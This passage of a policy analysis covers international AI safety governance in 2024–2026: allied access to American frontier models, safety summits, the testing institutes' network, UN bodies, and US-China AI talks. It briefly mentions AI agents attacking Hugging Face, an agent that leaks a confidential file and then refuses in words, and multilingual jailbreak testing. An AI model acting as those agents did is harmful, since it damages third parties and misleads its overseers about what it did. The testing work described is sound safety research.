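The wider Five Eyes group has worked mainly on cyber security advice. In April 2024 the five countries' cyber agencies published guidance on deploying AI systems securely, including how to protect model weights from theft. In June 2026 they jointly called on organisations to act on the fast-changing cyber risks from AI, as the British and Canadian governments noted in their October announcement.

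In the same month, the United States barred citizens of the other four countries from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cooperation on advice is therefore a poor guide to cooperation on models. Advice to companies is public, so sharing it with an ally reveals nothing that an adversary couldn't also read. Access to a model that can find unknown software flaws is much more valuable, and the American government made no exception for intelligence partners.

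One proposal for the institutes' network would have an inner group of intelligence partners share the most sensitive work. Such a group could exchange testing methods and warnings. But the proposal is weaker because members would not necessarily have the same models to test, and the American member would have far more to withhold than the others.

### How other allies compare

Britain has done better than most allies. Its institute was the only foreign government body to get Mythos Preview for safety testing. The Japanese and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office did not get it, although all were in friendly jurisdictions and Australia is also in the Five Eyes. The June order and the restriction on Mythos 5.1 then treated all four bodies alike. Published accounts of the October reversal concern only Britain's institute.

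Security ties alone can't explain Britain's advantage in testing, because Australia has similar ties and didn't get the same advantage. AI companies agreed to give Britain early access in 2023, before most other governments had anyone able to use it. Britain's institute has since become large and skilled enough that its tests are useful to the companies. A government that wants the same access may do better by hiring good testers than by relying on a treaty.

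In May, the EU was in contact with Anthropic about having European banks tested for security flaws, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026). After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the export order ended that offer days later. According to Chatham House, there were attempts at the G7 summit that month to negotiate a scheme for "trusted partners". Such a scheme could make allied access more regular, but it would also widen the gap between member countries and the rest.

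The EU's legal powers could help it obtain information from a developer that didn't want to cooperate. They would have been little use in June, when Anthropic had offered access but the American government forbade it. A company that faced a European fine for refusing access and an American penalty for granting it might decide not to release the model in Europe.

Australia's case shows that exposure to AI risks doesn't bring access to models. An American model broke into an Australian government website in June, but no published account suggests that Australia's testers then got early access to new American models.

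### What would make access dependable

Narayan said of the October arrangement that a country that depends on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. He was still confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

A few successful tests would not show that the institute's access is reliable. If the institute has the same chance, p, of being shut out of each release, its chance of getting access ten times in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. This is about 5% when p is 26%, so ten successes would be just compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with losing access to one model in four. It would take about 30 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 10%.

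The calculation is also too optimistic, because refusals cluster when a new danger appears or the governments fall out. Thirty successes during a quiet period could therefore mean very little. Access that continued through one serious trade dispute or cyber scare would be better evidence.

It also matters which models the British institute receives. The one it is known to have missed, Mythos 5.1, had looser safeguards than the public version and went only to approved partners. Testing the public models but missing the most dangerous ones would leave a government uninformed about the most serious risks. A fair record would count every model that American government testers receive and show how many the British institute also received.

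Timing can make an access agreement much less useful to an ally, even if nobody breaks it. In June an American executive order asked developers to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before release. If, hypothetically, the American review took 25 of those days and British testers had to wait for it to finish, they would have five days left. That might be enough to repeat a few standard tests but not to look for new ways around a model's safeguards. Testing in parallel or guaranteeing the ally a fixed minimum period would avoid the problem.

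Allies can't yet plan around the American review because they can't read its rules. The administration settled the process with technology companies in August, but it was unclear whether the details would be published, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of American organisations asked Trump in September to release the framework. They were mainly concerned with accountability at home, but publication would also let a foreign institute know when to expect a model and what could delay it.

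Written terms would help most if they covered refusals. An agreement could require Washington to give the British institute a reason for any refusal, through intelligence channels if necessary, and a date for reviewing the decision. It could also exempt named allied testers from any future export order on AI models, so that officials could stop foreign sales while safety tests continued. An American president could still override the agreement, but would have to do so openly, and the British government would hear about it from Washington rather than from Politico.

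## What the wider forums have produced

Most governments lack even the interrupted access to American models that Britain has had. They depend on wider forums to learn about AI risks or influence the rules. These forums have produced a shared scientific account of the dangers, some common methods for testing models and many declarations.

A promise has substance if an outsider could check whether it was kept. A company's promise to publish a safety plan by February meets this test, but a government's promise to support trustworthy AI does not. A forum's worth also depends on who belongs to it, what information its members exchange, and whether anyone behaves differently because of it. Changed behaviour is the hardest to establish, because a company may do what it promised for other reasons.

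### Four summits

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, invited China, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to involve all the leading AI powers. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration, as did the EU. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reproduces the passage on frontier models, in which the signatories said they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

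The summit also produced a narrower text on its second day, in which a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on a plan to test models before and after release. Later forums kept this division, in which all the governments describe the risks together but only friendly ones cooperate on testing.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration and agreed to link their safety institutes. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign the ministerial statement. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the most specific promises. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, describe the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

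Some companies published the frameworks they had promised, which is the part of the promise that outsiders can check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed, so those frameworks are poor evidence that Seoul changed anything. The frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are better evidence, because they appeared in the weeks around the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. The deadline probably had an effect, though publishing a framework is much easier than following it when that means holding back a profitable model.

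In Paris, about 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that included safety as one of many aims. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security.

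Washington did not publish a comparable list of objections to the text, but Vice President JD Vance explained the administration's position in his speech. According to Kraus (2025) in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that restricting AI would paralyse a very promising technology. Vance also warned countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments, but his main complaint was about regulation. Kraus adds that the administration particularly disliked European rules that expose American companies to large fines.

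As Kraus points out, France had already shifted the focus of its planned summit to action and investment before Donald Trump took office, and in late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models. French officials wanted to protect Mistral, a young French developer.

More than 80 countries, including China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and the United States and Britain were again among them. The declaration supported secure and trustworthy AI and relied on voluntary projects. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so he evidently did not consider the declaration a form of it. Several companies separately promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages.

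| Summit | Who signed the main government text | Safety and security in the text | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | US, UK, China and EU | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cyber and biology | An international scientific report; testing by a smaller group |
| Seoul, 2024 | US, UK and EU, but not China | Dangerous capabilities and risk thresholds | The institutes' network; company safety frameworks |
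| Paris, 2025 | China and EU, but not the US or UK | One aim among many | Large investment announcements |
| New Delhi, 2026 | US, UK and China | General support for secure and trustworthy AI | Voluntary work on usage data and testing in more languages |

### Why China is outside the institutes' network

The network of safety institutes grew out of the leaders' meeting in Seoul, where China was not a signatory. China's lack of a safety institute when the network first met in November 2024 only partly explains its absence, though it is the usual explanation. Kenya was a member at that meeting although, according to Digital Watch, it had only announced an initiative of this kind, so an unfinished institute did not keep a friendly government out.

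China's self-described counterpart to the institutes appeared in February 2025, which further weakened the explanation that China was left out of the network because it had no institute. Distrust is a more likely reason. Digital Watch describes the first institutes as concerned with national security and democratic values, and a network built on those aims was unlikely to include China. Security framing may have caused that distrust, but ordinary rivalry with China would have led to the same membership, so the membership alone does not show which was responsible.

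The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Its members share methods and run tests together, but they have no duty to share their findings on a particular model.

### What the network's joint tests found

The members have published results from three exercises. The models and tasks they chose show how a group with varied security arrangements can do technical work without revealing much.

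American, British and Singaporean testers led a pilot before the San Francisco meeting in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, for academic knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied document. Their main finding was that small differences in how each team set up the model could change its score, so two institutes that ran what looked like the same test might report different results.

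Before the Paris summit, the members carried out a second, larger exercise led by Singapore. Testers examined two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to make the models ignore their safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and kind of harm.

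The testers had both people and another language model mark the answers, and the automatic marker was less reliable in some languages than in others. That matters more than it may seem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu. In English the automatic marker catches 95% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. In Telugu it catches only 70% and wrongly flags 8%. The measured rates would be

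English: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.3%

Telugu: 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 14.2%

A difference in marking alone would make the model look noticeably less safe in Telugu, and a government without Telugu speakers on its testing team might never notice the error. Catching such errors is a technical advantage of wide membership, and an inner group of only English-speaking intelligence partners would have trouble reproducing it.

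In July 2025 the members turned to testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyber attacks. The testers ran existing public tests on both downloadable models and ones that companies keep on their own computers. An agent may refuse a request in words after it has sent the confidential file, so testers have to inspect each step it took as well as its final answer.

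The participants in the third exercise chose to focus on how to run such tests. They did not try to rank the models' abilities or present the exercise as a judgement on whether any model was safe to release. The published participant lists for the second and third exercises include Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission but not the United States, even though American companies make most of the models that worry the other members.

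The network has therefore done substantive technical work with a fairly wide membership, but on the less sensitive part of the subject. Its members could publish nearly all of this work because it involved released models and mostly public tasks. The exercises do not show that the network could also share tests of what information about weapons an unreleased model can provide.

### The EU as a tester and a regulator

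The EU takes part in the network through its AI Office, where a safety unit does the work of a safety institute. Digital Watch describes the unit as one of five specialised units in the office and puts the office's initial funding at €46.5 million. The office also drafts codes of practice with developers and investigates possible breaches of the AI Act, a power no other member of the network has.

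The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of a wide forum affecting companies. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice explaining how to comply, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

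The EU's record is evidence that a large group of countries can produce more than vague texts. However, its 27 member states already share courts, a budget and a market, and pass many of their laws by majority vote, while a summit of 80 countries has none of these arrangements. The EU's example suggests that the number of countries is less of an obstacle than the lack of institutions that can overrule or penalise a member.

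The office's double role can make companies wary of having it test their models. Digital Watch also warns that the office's centralised procedures could slow its response to new dangers, and doubts whether the safety unit has enough staff and money to test models as the British institute does.

### A shared account of the evidence

The International AI Safety Report is the most lasting product of Bletchley. Governments there agreed to support a scientific review of advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026.

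The International AI Safety Report assesses published research, so it can be written without any government's secrets. Because it does not recommend policies, officials can accept its account of a risk without accepting anyone's plan for dealing with it. Even so, the United States, which supported the first edition, declined to back the second. The report's influence on conduct is hard to trace, but it gives a small country without its own AI testers a reliable place to start.

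The UN has created a similar body with wider backing. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary of the evidence. The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject with companies and researchers, and scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither deals with military AI or can impose rules.

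The United States opposed even this panel when the Assembly approved its members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two American scientists still serve on it, since its members do not represent governments.

By September 2026 the panel had issued its first thematic brief. El Balad, an Egyptian news site, reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the brief and invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work. Their input would help because a panel that relies on published papers will learn about an incident inside a company only after the company or its government discloses it.

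### China's proposed organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, is a more openly political project that would cover access to AI and common rules as well as safety. Beijing proposed basing it in Shanghai and invited all countries to join, especially developing ones. President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn.

The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, would object even more strongly to this body because China would host it. Kraus notes that the White House's 2025 action plan already criticised "too many" international efforts for favouring burdensome regulation. For other governments, the body's value would depend on what members receive. Training and computing power could help a poorer country use AI, but would not help it understand the risks of Chinese models. Warnings about accidents at Chinese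 companies would be more useful, and only a forum that includes China can provide them.

### Military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military uses of AI, which most safety forums avoid. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint, which included human involvement in decisions on nuclear weapons, but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. None of the three texts was binding. States may be dropping out as the wording becomes more demanding, though the change of American administration between the second and third summits could also explain the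 American refusal.

### The Call for Control

The Hugging Face attack and other incidents of 2026 brought loss of control back to the top of diplomatic agendas. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and lists the first 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission.

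The signatories wanted companies to adopt open safety protocols that required testing before release and gave independent evaluators enough access. They wanted governments and regional bodies to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted testing. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI reached certain levels of capability.

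These requests are much more specific than the Paris statement of 2025. But the leaders demanded "mandatory" testing from companies, which cannot impose it on one another, and did not promise to pass laws requiring it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the leaders' statement is not binding, creates no agency, and leaves the capability thresholds for later negotiation.

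The signatories were politically varied, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that safeguards need international cooperation because AI risks cross borders.

The absentees mattered more, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among them. Only five of the ten members of the institutes' network signed, counting the Commission's signature as the EU's. The signatories could not carry out much of their own programme because the countries with the most advanced developers or the most experienced testers were largely missing.

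Trump addressed the General Assembly the next day. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes him rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He objected to international control as such, and that objection would apply to a small group of allies with regulatory powers as much as to the UN.

Some campaigners thought the statement too timid. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights organisation, argued that a global deal would take years while companies carried on as before. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. He is probably right that enforcement would be faster, but it would not help Kenya or Singapore much if American prosecutors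 chose not to act, and an international institution is partly meant for countries in that position.

### The Paris Call

In November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers. Six governments signed the resulting Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

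The governments and companies agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, and recognised the institutes' network as a way to make results comparable. They also promised to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository.

According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers committed to disclosing their models' known risks, admitting qualified independent evaluators and setting up ways to interrupt a system. Governments intended to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. The signatories also agreed to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and to consider a dedicated mechanism for cooperation.

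Outsiders could check several of these promises, for example by seeing whether the repository exists and whether a developer has let evaluators in. But how much governments must share depends largely on what counts as "non-sensitive". A government that regards any result about cyber attacks as a security matter can keep the promise and publish almost nothing of use to a foreign hospital. Security framing could therefore leave the repository with little useful content even if nobody leaves the agreement.

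The attendance was wider than the list of signatures. Britain and Japan took part, as did Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, noticed that the list of participants included no official representative of the EU, despite its role in making the rules. (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an early endorser, but the Canadian government's list does not.)

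BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the declaration, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce its commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the contents but that voluntary standards had failed before. The Seoul commitments support his view only in part, since companies did publish the documents they had promised. But describing a dangerous model conflicts with their interests far less than stopping one, which they also promised to do.

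### Canada's proposed board

Canada signed both autumn statements and wants a permanent body. Evan Solomon, its AI minister, called a meeting with other ministers on 18 September, three days before the Call for Control. The Cabinet Office describes the other ministers as "like-minded", whereas Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* says he met G20 ministers. The G20 includes China, Russia and the United States, so the two descriptions could suggest quite different meetings. Both would be accurate if he met like-minded ministers from G20 countries, but neither account names the participants or reports a joint decision.

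The following week Solomon talked with G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister and a former chair of the Financial Stability Board, had suggested a similar AI body. The financial board monitors risks and recommends standards, and both the United States and China belong to it. It cannot enforce its recommendations, so it relies on national regulators and on members reviewing one another's progress.

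That model may be hard to copy. A finance ministry that accepts one of the financial board's recommendations can usually tell a bank supervisor to apply it. Most safety institutes cannot give orders to an AI company, so in many countries the new board would have few ways to get its recommendations applied. Its proposed role in testing before release also goes further than the financial board's role, because the new board would need access to products that companies regard as secret.

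The board was still a proposal in December. Solomon said on 3 December that it had become "more urgent" after attacks on Canadian government systems, but when reporters asked whether it would definitely be set up, he said Canada was working with its allies (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 for 2027 and is aiming for agreement among this wider group, which includes both AI powers. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and accounts for 85% of the world's economic output, according to the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*. Keir Starmer presented the summit as a meeting about growth when he announced it in November 2025.

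His successor, Andy Burnham, changed the emphasis. In September 2026 he told the UN that Britain would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for safe AI, as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reports. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact". The leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

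10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the compact. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should benefit from AI, while bad actors are kept away from it. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December.

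The institute made the case for urgency in a letter to Burnham, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. It wrote that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also said it was "highly uncertain" whether AI would outrun human control. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act.

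The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham would need American and Chinese consent. Enikos, summarising a Politico report, says he was likely to begin with private talks and avoid a serious push in Miami, where Trump was due to hand over the G20 presidency. Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, a remark quoted in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

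One senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the approach would have to resemble a coalition of the willing. The G20 has some precedent for this, since its other members adopted a declaration without the United States when it boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. But a compact without the United States would be less useful than a trade statement without it, because most leading AI developers are American.

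Britain's absence from the first lists of signatories to the Call for Control and the Paris Call may have been tactical. A government that hopes to bring Trump into an agreement has a reason to avoid texts he has attacked, and in September Britain was also trying to regain access to American models. This is a guess about motive, but if it is correct, dependence on the United States made Britain more cautious in the wider forums.

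### Whether inclusion costs substance

The forums differ more in what they promise than their size alone would suggest.

| Forum | Membership | Information exchanged | Commitments | Evidence of changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Very wide, with China | Mainly official positions | General for governments; specific for companies at Seoul | Some companies published their first safety frameworks |
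| Institutes' network | Ten members at its first meeting, without China | Methods and results from joint tests | Voluntary | Institutes compared and refined their methods; no clear effect on a release |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts from 30 countries, with China | Assessments of published research | None | Difficult to trace |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Expert briefs and official positions | None on developers | Too early to judge |
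| China's proposed organisation | Open invitation | Depends on its final design | General aims in the 2025 proposal | Not yet a fair test |
| REAIM summits | 35 signatories in 2026, without the US or China | Principles and official positions | Voluntary | No clear effect |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the Commission | None directly | Requests, with details left open | Too early to judge |
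| Paris Call | Six governments and ten companies at first | Test findings, if the repository opens | Voluntary but partly checkable | Too early to judge |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if it agrees | Proposed testing standards | Under negotiation | None possible yet |

The wider forums exchange less sensitive information than the British and American institutes did when they tested unreleased models together, which supports the allies-first view. But a forum's declaration may be weak for reasons other than its large membership.

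The G7 is a useful comparison because its membership stayed the same. In 2023 its members produced a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and invest in cybersecurity. Kraus found that their 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". China took part on neither occasion. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) connect the change with a broader turn towards innovation and competition. Similarly, the United States, Britain and China signed both the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but the earlier Bletchley declaration was more direct about catastrophic risks.

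The Manchester Compact could provide better evidence because Britain published its four guardrails before the main negotiations. If the guardrail on independent experts disappears from the final text, and the drafts show that negotiators removed it to win a particular country's signature, then inclusion will have measurably weakened the agreement. If the guardrail survives, or if the whole text becomes vague before the reluctant countries have seen it, then something other than inclusion explains any weakness in the text.

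The institutes' network could run a similar test for information sharing by counting the findings, not already public, that its members share in the year before and the year after a new member joins. If China joined as an observer and the count soon fell sharply, with no similar fall in what the same institutes share in pairs, that would be strong evidence for keeping the group small.

In 2025 and 2026, the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, withheld its support from the scientific report and voted against the UN panel, while China signed the statement and supported the report and the panel. Supporters of small groups usually worry that China would weaken or exploit an agreement, but if American objections strip the Manchester Compact of its substance, keeping China out would not have prevented that.

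## What the United States and China have agreed

The United States has resisted agreements on AI among many countries but has been willing to negotiate with China one on one. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. By early December they had published no rules for using the channel, and neither appears to have confirmed that the dialogue took place in November as planned.

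### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as an exercise in "setting up the table" that produced no concrete cooperation.

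The choice of delegates may have been part of the problem. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, and the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American one, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, cite Geneva as a reason to send senior officials and technical experts together next time. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks until more than two years after Geneva.

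In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that China's official summary made the same point. The United States had pressed China for months to discuss nuclear arms, and China had resisted. China had little wish to discuss limits because it had far fewer operational warheads, about 500 by the Pentagon's estimate, compared with 1,770 for the United States.

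The Lima statement avoided that dispute. It did not require either country to give up a weapon, admit an inspector or explain how its officers use AI. The lack of such requirements probably made the statement easier to agree on, but it also means that nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the statement changed anything.

### Trade officials take over

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would start a new dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also spoke of keeping advanced models away from non-state actors. Rivals can discuss this danger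 easily because neither has to accuse the other of causing it.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months after the May agreement, so that attack can't explain why the talks resumed. But the attack and the incidents that followed gave officials a reason to want a warning line.

On 20 September Bessent met for about eight hours in New York with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier and lead trade negotiator. Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* reports that the American side proposed a way for the countries to notify each other of incidents such as security threats. Bessent said the next day that he also wanted protocols "so both sides can agree on what the leading AI dangers are". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* gives his examples as uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no government.

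China's commerce ministry counts the conversation between Bessent and He as the dialogue's first session, according to its statement in Wallstreetcn's *商务部* (2026). Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the ministry also places the dialogue inside the existing trade consultations. Economic officials had therefore replaced the diplomats and security officials of 2024. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet, and its spokeswoman referred him to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

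The advantages of the arrangement are that Bessent and He meet often and that both can take a question straight to their presidents. But it exposes AI safety work to trade disputes, as Britain's technology deal did, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the channel at their Washington summit, and each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

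| | White House text | Chinese State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so the two texts should cover the same technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Beijing kept "AI" in its own text. A few days earlier, Bessent had also used "AI", calling the talks the "US-China AI dialogue".

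The difference could still cause disagreement if, for example, a Chinese official took "SI incidents" to mean accidents with only the most advanced systems. American officials might then count an accident with an ordinary model as an incident when their Chinese counterparts did not. A shared definition would prevent this, and Bessent's protocols might supply one.

Neither text explains when to use the channel, which is a more serious gap. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but that is a separate project.

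The leaders also described the purpose of the talks differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry then called the dialogue an "important pathway" for governing AI worldwide and asked for the UN to have the central role. Beijing can present the two-party talks as a step towards general rules, an outcome Trump strongly opposes.

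### What Bessent said about testing

Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between them.

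Exchanging testing practices would go further than the exchange of views agreed in September. How much further depends on whether "best practices" covers only general testing rules or also more sensitive techniques.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary didn't list testing or human judgement among the subjects. In an essay for the Chinese outlet Caixin, though, Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

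### The Shenzhen account of military AI

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

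China does not appear to have confirmed this. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* gives a longer version in which Xi also calls for more communication and coordination on AI security risks. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's account, but they are a proposal, and the published passage doesn't mention armed forces.

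VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the same day was an obvious place for it. The declaration repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

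Bessent's version covers many more decisions than the Lima statement, but its wording is weaker. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target a machine has chosen is "involved" in the decision, though few people would say he controls it. Bessent also used both "any military decisions" and "major" ones. Neither government has explained which operations count or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

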